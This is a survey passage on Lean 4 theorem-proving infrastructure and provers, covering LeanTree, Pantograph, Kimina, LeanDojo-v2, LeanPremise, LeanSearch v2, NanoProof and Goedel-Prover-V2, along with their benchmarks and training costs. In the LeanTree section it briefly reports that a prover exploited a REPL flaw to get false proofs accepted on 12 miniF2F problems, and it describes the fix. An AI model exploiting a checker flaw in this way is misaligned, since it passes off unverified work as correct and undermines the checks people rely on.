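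The number of possible tactic sequences grows quickly in longer proofs. Suppose each of two cases takes three tactics and the model proposes four at every step. A search over the combined state has up to 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences, compared with 2 × 4³ = 128 for two separate searches. Best-first search tries only some of these, but it must still rank many states that differ only in a case it has already solved.

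*Pantograph* (2024) presents a tool from Stanford that lets the prover choose which goal to work on. In its manual mode, applying a tactic to one goal returns only the goals that follow from it, and the tool sets the others aside until the prover recalls them. HyperTree Proof Search had already handled goals separately in Lean 3, but Meta never released a working version of its software.

Some goals cannot be proved separately at first. To prove 2 ≤ 5 by transitivity, for example, a prover needs some number z with 2 ≤ z and z ≤ 5. If it worked on the two inequalities independently, it might choose a different z for each. Pantograph reports which goals share a placeholder like z. Once the prover has chosen a value, such as z = 3, it can work on the two goals separately.

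Pantograph can also resume an unfinished proof. Lean programmers mark a gap with the word "sorry", and Pantograph turns every gap in a file into a goal. This suits models that write an outline first and fill in the details later. LeanDojo cannot resume proofs this way because its extraction and its interface are separate programs. Pantograph's developers say that writing the tool entirely in Lean, without outside dependencies such as the container software Docker, further increased its speed, but their paper gives no timings comparing it with LeanDojo.

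### LeanTree: breaking up the tactics as well

An interface that separates goals does not change the training data. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) object that LeanDojo's dataset leaves compound tactics as the programmer wrote them. The three lines of code above count as one "cases" tactic, and in real proofs such a tactic can run to ten lines or more. A model trained on it has to learn to write the whole proof by cases in one step. Researchers can discard these examples, but that leaves less training data. Pantograph's extraction has the same drawback.

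Kripner and Straka, who work at Charles University in Prague, built LeanTree to convert such proofs into trees of small steps. For the example, the tree contains:

| Goal | Tactic |
|---|---|
| q ∨ p, given p ∨ q | cases h |
| q ∨ p, given p | exact Or.inr hp |
| q ∨ p, given q | exact Or.inl hq |

LeanTree first identifies which goal each tactic affects. It then splits compound tactics. A chain of rewrites becomes one tactic per rewrite, and a calculation written as a series of equalities becomes one lemma per line, plus a last step that joins them. Finally, LeanTree regroups goals that share a placeholder and runs the whole tree in Lean from the root.

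The resulting dataset has 92,927 trees, all of which passed this last check. It omits 9.53% of Mathlib's tactic proofs because LeanTree could not verify every step of the converted proofs. Each node records the size and depth of the proof below it, so a model can learn to estimate how far a goal is from completion. LeanDojo's data lacks these labels, but Kripner and Straka credit LeanDojo with the premise records that a retrieval-based prover needs for training, so the two datasets serve partly different purposes.

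LeanTree builds on the Lean REPL to run tactics, the community tool that Hu and colleagues had used for miniCTX. Kripner and Straka found that the REPL's step-by-step mode could accept false proofs, because it did not send the result of each tactic to Lean's kernel, which makes the final check. Their prover exploited this on 12 problems in the validation half of miniF2F. In April 2025, the REPL's maintainers made it recheck the entire proof after every tactic. The new check can reject correct proofs that split into branches, because the other branches look unfinished from inside any one of them. LeanTree instead checks only what each tactic adds, and its developers also rerun every finished proof in ordinary Lean.

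### Kimina Lean Server: checking whole proofs in bulk

A model that writes a complete proof in one pass does not need to try out single tactics. Training it with reinforcement learning requires a program that can check huge numbers of finished proofs and report the errors. *Kimina Lean Server* (Dos Santos, 2025) announced such a program in April 2025, after the Kimina team had used it to train its own whole-proof model, Kimina-Prover.

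The server manages many copies of the Lean REPL in parallel. Before Lean can check even a short proof, it usually has to load Mathlib, which often takes longer than the check itself. According to the conference paper *Kimina Lean Server*, the server avoids most of this loading by keeping copies of Lean running with their libraries loaded and sending each new proof to a copy that already has the right ones.

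Published measurements show how much this saves:

- Shen and Shi (2026), in *Keep the Proof State Live*, cite a speedup of 1.94 times from Kimina's reuse of loaded libraries.
- *AXLE* (2026) compares three ways of checking 5,000 competition proofs. Starting Lean afresh for each proof was about half as fast as using Kimina or AXLE, a cloud service that also keeps Mathlib loaded. Kimina was slightly faster than AXLE, which isolates every request in its own process for safety.
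- *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) reports an average of 0.164 seconds per proof for Kimina and 0.179 for the researchers' own software, on 10,000 proofs with 64 copies of Lean.

Shen and Shi point out that Kimina still has to process a theorem from the top each time, even if two attempts differ only in the last tactic. They modified Lean to save the proof state at each gap in an outline and try many tactics from there. On 45 outlines, this was on average 14 times as fast as their baseline, which rebuilt the file for every tactic on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. Interactive tools such as LeanDojo and Pantograph already keep earlier states available, so the figure is weak evidence of a speedup over them.

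None of these comparisons includes LeanDojo, so any speed advantage over it in bulk checking remains unmeasured. The case for replacing it for this work therefore rests on the tools' different purposes.

### From Lean Copilot to LeanDojo-v2

At Caltech, Anima Anandkumar, a co-author of the original LeanDojo paper, continued the project with a changing group of colleagues. Hsiang, George and colleagues (2026), in *LeanDojo-v2*, describe how the later tools build on the earlier ones:

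| Project | Reused | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Lean Copilot (2024) | ReProver's models | Tactic suggestions in the editor where people write Lean |
| LeanAgent (2024) | ReProver and its premise retriever | Training on one Lean repository after another, from easier to harder |
| LeanDojo-v2 | LeanDojo's extraction, LeanAgent's training method, Pantograph's interface and search | Fine-tuning of other open models, whole-proof generation, a Lean editor |

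LeanAgent measures a theorem's difficulty by the number of steps in its proof. It labels roughly a third of the extracted theorems, those with the shortest proofs, as easy and trains first on the repositories with the most easy theorems.

LeanDojo-v2 combines these pieces in one library. Hsiang and colleagues argue that most earlier tools were separate research projects, which go out of date and take effort to maintain. With about a dozen lines of Python, a user can now extract the proofs from a repository, fine-tune a model such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on them, and have it attempt the theorems whose proofs still have gaps. For tactic-by-tactic proofs, Pantograph runs the tactics and conducts the search. LeanDojo-v2 can also call large models hosted elsewhere, so people working in the editor no longer need to install the software that Lean Copilot uses to run models locally, and the build time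 drops from over ten minutes to a few seconds.

The team presented LeanDojo-v2 at NeurIPS 2025 and posted the paper online in November 2026. The paper contains no benchmark scores, so it does not show whether the switch to Pantograph helps prove more theorems. Yang co-wrote Lean Copilot and, in 2025, Goedel-Prover, which generates whole proofs, but is not an author of LeanAgent or LeanDojo-v2.

### Was LeanDojo still the default in 2026?

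By March 2026, LeanDojo's maintainers had marked the original repository as deprecated. They asked people to use LeanDojo-v2 for all new projects and planned to move the new code into the old repository. Two months later, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, called LeanDojo "the default environment for Lean ML work".

OptProver shows that researchers still relied on LeanDojo despite its deprecation, but Yao gives no usage figures, and other recent projects use different tools. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) describes a prover that uses Kimina. The prover's developers extended Kimina to extract syntax trees, which LeanDojo could already do. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) also uses Kimina, for proofs about computer programs. *LeanFlow* (2026) checks edits to Lean files with LeanProbe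 and LeanInteract, a Python wrapper around the Lean REPL. Yao's survey lists Pantograph and LeanInteract as more recent infrastructure, along with agents such as Ax-Prover that connect general-purpose language models to Lean through a standard protocol for tools.

*Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (June 2025) presents a system in which large language models outline a proof and BFS-Prover helps fill the gaps. The system interacts with Lean through the REPL, but it still benefits from LeanDojo because BFS-Prover was trained on LeanDojo's data.

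The Lean versions also suggest that LeanDojo's remaining users were continuing from older setups. OptProver ran on Lean 4.10.0, the same version as DoBeVi a year earlier, while LeanTree's dataset uses 4.27 and LeanFlow's developers were testing on a preview of 4.30 in May 2026. This does not prove that LeanDojo had stopped working on newer versions, because developers have good reason to keep a prover on the version of Mathlib it was trained on.

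Yao's description fits the step-by-step provers that descend from BFS-Prover. Across the wider field, though, the Lean REPL is more plausibly the default, since Kimina, LeanInteract and LeanTree all build on it.

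## Retrieval, open models and the cost of research, 2025 to 2026

ReProver retrieved premises for the next tactic, but by 2026 newer retrievers were retrieving them for a whole proof. The strongest open provers had by then mostly dropped retrieval from their training and started from large pretrained models that few universities could have afforded to train. Cheaper research continued in smaller projects, including one that ran ReProver's original models on a single old GPU.

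### A retriever for a Lean hammer

A hammer is a tool that fills small gaps in a proof. It selects premises, passes them and the goal to a conventional automatic prover, and rebuilds the resulting proof in the proof assistant. Isabelle has long had a successful hammer. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) introduced LeanHammer, the first general-purpose hammer for Lean, which selects premises with a new retriever called LeanPremise.

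LeanPremise ranks accessible premises by cosine similarity, as ReProver's retriever does. The main difference is that ReProver's retriever is trained to retrieve the premises named in the next tactic, while LeanPremise is trained to retrieve every premise used in the entire proof, including lemmas that an automatic tactic applied without naming them.

One of the paper's examples is a theorem that y and gcd x y are equal up to an invertible factor, such as −1, exactly when y divides x. LeanHammer first splits this into two directions. For one, the outside prover needs only two of the 16 premises it receives, including the fact that gcd x y divides x. For the other, LeanHammer applies a retrieved lemma directly and then proves the two remaining goals. The human proof in Mathlib is a single expression with no tactics, so LeanDojo's extraction would have produced no training examples from it.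 LeanPremise's extraction, which extends the ntp-toolkit from the miniCTX project, covers proofs with and without tactics.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced ReProver's squared loss. For a state s, a right premise p⁺ and the wrong premises p⁻ in the same batch, training pushes this ratio towards 1:

$$\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(s,p^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(s,p^+)/\tau}+\sum_{p^-}e^{\mathrm{sim}(s,p^-)/\tau}}$$

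With τ = 0.05, as in the paper, a correct premise with similarity 0.6 and a single wrong one with 0.5 already give a ratio of 0.88. ReProver's loss for the same pair is 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41, because it reaches zero only when the similarities are exactly 1 and 0. The new loss depends mainly on how the premises are ranked, which is what matters for retrieval.

For comparison, the team ran LeanDojo's extraction script on a newer version of Mathlib and retrained ReProver's retriever on the extracted data. They then tested LeanHammer on about 500 Mathlib theorems, using premises from different sources. The last column counts a theorem if any of four LeanHammer variants proved it.

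| Source of premises | Right premises in the top 32 (%) | Proved, full LeanHammer (%) | Proved by any variant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| ReProver, retrained | 38.7 | 12.0 | 22.3 |
| MePo, which compares symbols without machine learning | 42.1 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| LeanPremise, largest model | 72.7 | 30.1 | 33.3 |
| The human proof | – | 41.0 | 43.0 |

The full LeanHammer scored lower with ReProver's premises than with none, because of the part that applies retrieved lemmas directly. When the team turned that part off and sent the premises only to the external prover, ReProver's premises raised the score from 16.9% to 20.5%. LeanHammer spends search time trying useless premises, while ReProver's own generator is a language model that can ignore them.

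ReProver's scores in the table come from a task it was not trained for. On its original task, finding the premises used in the next tactic, the retrained model found about 38% in its top ten, close to the original result. Zhu and colleagues attribute LeanPremise's lead to the whole-proof target, the richer data and probably the new loss. They also trained a version of LeanPremise on more crudely extracted data, and its share of correct premises on the validation theorems fell only from 71.9% to 66.8%. This version kept the whole-proof target, so the target may well account for much of LeanPremise's lead.

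Training the largest LeanPremise model took 6.5 days on one A6000, or 156 GPU hours, somewhat more than training all of ReProver. The team released its code, data and models, including the retrained baselines. Premise selection remains a bottleneck for newer hammers. *Hammering with Vampire in Lean* (2026) presents a hammer that proved 21,158 Mathlib theorems that no other tested tool could prove in the same time. The hammer does not select its own premises, and its developers list selection from the full library as future work.

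### LeanSearch v2: planning before searching

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSearch v2*, look for the few library results on which a whole theorem rests. One example is the theorem that (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1), for a prime p, does not factor into smaller polynomials with integer coefficients. The classical proof makes a substitution and applies a test called Eisenstein's criterion. In Lean, three existing lemmas give a much shorter proof:

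- The quotient equals the sum 1 + x + … + xᵖ⁻¹.
- This sum is the p-th cyclotomic polynomial, one of a well-studied family.
- Every cyclotomic polynomial is irreducible.

The lemmas are in three distant parts of Mathlib, and the theorem does not mention cyclotomic polynomials. A retriever that compares premises with the current proof state, as ReProver does, has little to go on. LeanSearch v2 therefore plans a proof first:

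1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes an outline, with a search query in ordinary language for each step.
2. A search engine looks for matching results in Mathlib, using plain-language descriptions that another model wrote in advance.
3. A third model discards irrelevant results, and may discard all of them.
4. Claude judges whether the library supports the outline. If not, it revises the outline and the search starts again, up to three times.

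The system then merges the lists for the different steps. A lemma in position i of a list, counting from zero, gets 1/log₂(i + 2) points. First place is worth 1 point and second place 0.63, so a lemma that comes second for two steps ranks above one that comes first for a single step.

Gao and colleagues tested this on 69 theorems recently added to Mathlib. Experts listed the key premises of each proof and grouped those that could replace one another. The table shows the average share of these groups with at least one premise in the top ten results.

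| System | Input | Groups found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LeanPremise | Proof state | 4.8 |
| ReProver | Proof state | 5.5 |
| LeanStateSearch | Proof state | 9.3 |
| DIVER, retriever only | Description and formal statement | 24.7 |
| DIVER, full system | Description and formal statement | 38.0 |
| LeanSearch v2 | Description and formal statement | 46.1 |

Gao and colleagues say the systems in the first three rows scored low because they look for premises that help with the current state rather than the whole proof. This explanation fits ReProver better than LeanPremise, which trained on the premises of whole proofs and still found only 4.8%. Other differences probably mattered too. ReProver searched the premises in LeanDojo Benchmark, which may lack some lemmas that the new proofs need. DIVER's retriever, a general-purpose model with four billion parameters, used a plain-language description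 of each theorem and found 24.7% without any planning. The test is therefore weak evidence about how well ReProver finds premises for a single tactic.

The team also tested whether better retrieval leads to more proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 100 graduate-level algebra problems, with eight rounds of correction. It solved four without retrieval, seven with LeanStateSearch, 16 with the best rival system and 20 with LeanSearch v2. The test did not include ReProver. LeanSearch v2 also gave Claude the proof outline, so some of its advantage may come from the outline rather than the retrieved premises.

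LeanSearch v2 trains no model of its own, but every search calls a commercial model several times. Gao and colleagues ran the planning stage only once per problem because repeating it every round would have cost too much. They acknowledge that strong agents can make up for a weak retriever by rephrasing their queries or proving a missing lemma themselves.

They also expect their method to work on libraries written by AI, which can already be much larger than Mathlib. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, reported that Claude used the lab's platform to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof took 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib.

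### Repairing ReProver's failed tactics

When Lean rejects a tactic, ReProver discards both the tactic and the error message. In *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026), Deng, Farber and colleagues at Purdue University tested whether a second model could use the message to fix the tactic during the search. They trained no models. ReProver's public retriever and generator proposed tactics, LeanDojo ran them, and an existing four-billion-parameter repair model received each failed tactic with the proof state and the error. All experiments ran on one V100 GPU.

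The team varied the number of tactics proposed at each state and the number of repairs allowed for each failure. The table gives some of the results for 1,990 theorems from LeanDojo's benchmark, with a ten-minute limit per theorem.

| Candidate tactics | Repairs allowed | Mean seconds per theorem | Proved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 54.9 | 20.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 83.9 | 23.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 116.0 | 29.9 |
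| 5 | 1 | 191.6 | 33.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 200.5 | 34.8 |
| 8 | 1 | 367.3 | 38.7 |

With five candidates, one repair raised the success rate from 29.9% to 33.5% but made the average search 65% longer. Eight candidates without repair took about as long but proved 34.8%, or about 26 more theorems.

Deng and colleagues consider average times misleading because theorems that run into the time limit inflate them. They prefer to count the theorems proved within a fixed time. By that measure, one repair helped at nearly every time limit. With eight candidates, the gain was 0.6 percentage points at 100 seconds and 2.8 at 600. But these gains come from comparing searches with the same number of candidates, so they leave open whether raising that number would help more than repair does.

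Deng and colleagues tested at most eight candidates, far fewer than the 64 ReProver used when it scored 48.6% on the random split in Lean 4, though the two tests used different samples of theorems. They find repair most valuable when there are few candidates, so it might add little to ReProver's usual search.

The repair model mostly fixed shallow mistakes. In the run with eight candidates and one repair, it fixed 6.2% of 89,634 rejected tactics. The rate was 14.6% when a simplification had made no progress, 5.4% when the tactic contained a name Lean did not recognize, and 1.8% when an expression had the wrong type. Repair is therefore a poor substitute for finding the right premise.

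The study shows that researchers can still test an idea with LeanDojo's models using relatively little compute. Based on average times, the searches for all 16 settings would take about 1,500 hours on the V100 if run one after another. The actual total was probably lower, since some searches seem to have run at the same time.

### NanoProof: a prover trained from scratch

Kripner and Straka trained NanoProof from scratch, whereas ReProver builds on ByT5, a small pretrained model. They first trained a network with one billion parameters on ten billion tokens of mathematical text and code, then fine-tuned it on 258,000 proof steps from their LeanTree dataset.

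NanoProof was trained by attempting about 97,000 competition-style problems and learning from the proofs it found. Its search follows that of AlphaProof, a closed system from Google DeepMind. The network proposes tactics and estimates how deep the rest of the proof will be, which helps guide the search. The system removes unnecessary steps from each proof before learning from it. In one case, it cut a proof that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) from 30 tactics to three.

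NanoProof proved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems at pass@16. This was below InternLM2-StepProver's best score from 2024, but that system had a head start from specialized pretraining. Kripner and Straka estimated the computation behind several provers from the hardware used and the running time, or from model size where the hardware was unknown:

| Prover | Arithmetic operations | What the estimate covers |
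|---|---|---|
| ReProver | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | Training and testing, without ByT5 |
| NanoProof | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | All training, and the final test |
| ReProver | 1.3 × 10²¹ | Training and testing, with ByT5 |
| HyperTree Proof Search | 3.4 × 10²² | Training |
| BFS-Prover | At least 7.6 × 10²³ | Pretraining of its base model only |
| AlphaProof | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Training and testing |

NanoProof needed less than a third of ReProver's computation, if ReProver's total includes ByT5. Its training took 65 GPU-hours on A100s and 180 on AMD MI250s, and the final test took another 44. These figures cover one complete run and exclude preliminary experiments, two further runs of the practice stage, and the work of writing the practice problems in Lean, which others had already done. Developing a similar system would therefore require a larger budget than reproducing this one.

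Kripner and Straka say that NanoProof's weights, training data, extraction tool and training code are all released. The ingredients they list do not include LeanDojo's code, data or models. NanoProof continues LeanDojo's approach to open research but does not use premise retrieval, ReProver's main idea.

### Goedel-Prover-V2: strong models with expensive ancestors

Kaiyu Yang, by then at Meta, also co-authored a much stronger open prover. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) reported 88.1% on miniF2F at pass@32 for a 32-billion-parameter model. The prover writes a whole proof at once. When it can then read Lean's error messages and revise the proof twice, the score rises to 90.4%. An eight-billion-parameter version reached 84.6%. NanoProof's test used fewer attempts and a different version of miniF2F, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 37 percentage points.

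The team fine-tuned Qwen3, Alibaba's family of general-purpose language models, on proofs generated by DeepSeek-Prover-V2. They also used the larger version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which has 671 billion parameters, to produce examples of corrected proofs, using 144 H100 GPUs. To get problems of suitable difficulty, they turned unfinished goals from failed proofs into new exercises and had a language model write easier or harder variants of existing problems.

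Reinforcement learning followed. Late in training, the model's attempts at a problem became too similar, which hurts when it has 32 tries. The team countered this by averaging its parameters θ with those of the model it started from, θ₀:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta,\qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

Lin, Tang and colleagues conclude that progress at the frontier does not require extremely large models, vast computing resources or proprietary technology. This is a fair description of using the finished prover, since the smaller model outscored DeepSeek's at one-eightieth of the size. But their training depended on DeepSeek's very large model, and they used Claude Sonnet 4, a proprietary model, to create the first 50,000 examples for the tool that translates problems into Lean.

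Other developers can build on the result without paying for any of this. *Gödel's Poetry* describes a system that first attempts a direct proof with Goedel-Prover-V2. If that fails, the system uses retrieval to help break the theorem into parts. Retrieval here is added to a finished prover that was trained without it.

### What the projects released

Kripner and Straka write that the stronger open-weight provers are released without their training data or training pipeline. Lin, Tang and colleagues state that they released models, code and data, and repeat this in the 2026 conference version of their paper.

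The model's Hugging Face page, Goedel-LM's *Goedel-Prover-V2-8B*, supports only part of that statement. It offers the two models, instructions and scripts for running them, and MathOlympiadBench, a set of 360 problems for testing provers, but it lists no training data or training code. "Data" in the paper could therefore mean the test set, but the page predates the paper, so the team may have released more afterwards. Kripner and Straka's claim is also too broad in at least one other case, because the InternLM team had published proofs found by InternLM2.5-StepProver.

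| Project | Weights | Training data | Training code | Training cost | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReProver | Open | Open | Open | 120 GPU hours | ByT5 |
| LeanPremise | Open | Open | Open | 156 GPU hours | A small public text model |
| NanoProof | Open | Open | Open | 245 GPU hours | No pretrained model |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Open | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 144 H100s for one step | Qwen3 and DeepSeek's proofs |

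Open weights are enough to run a prover or add a component, as Deng and colleagues did with ReProver. Researchers also need the data and code to find out why a prover works or whether test problems leaked into its training. The training cost determines whether they can afford to repeat the experiment. LeanSearch v2 is hard to classify in the table because its code, data and benchmarks are public, but reproducing its best results requires paying for a model that its owner can change or withdraw.

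Yang's published views on the field emphasize cooperation more than any particular kind of release. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), a position paper Yang co-wrote, ends with the hope of uniting fragmented efforts and building a community with a clear roadmap. It also acknowledges that AI researchers' focus on benchmarks has limits, since mathematicians use AI in many other ways, such as brainstorming and searching the literature. Its conclusion sets no standard for publishing data or limiting compute, and Yang's own projects differ on both points. LeanDojo's release included everything needed to retrain a modest prover, while Goedel-Prover-V2 is a far stronger prover that other researchers can use but very few could rebuild.
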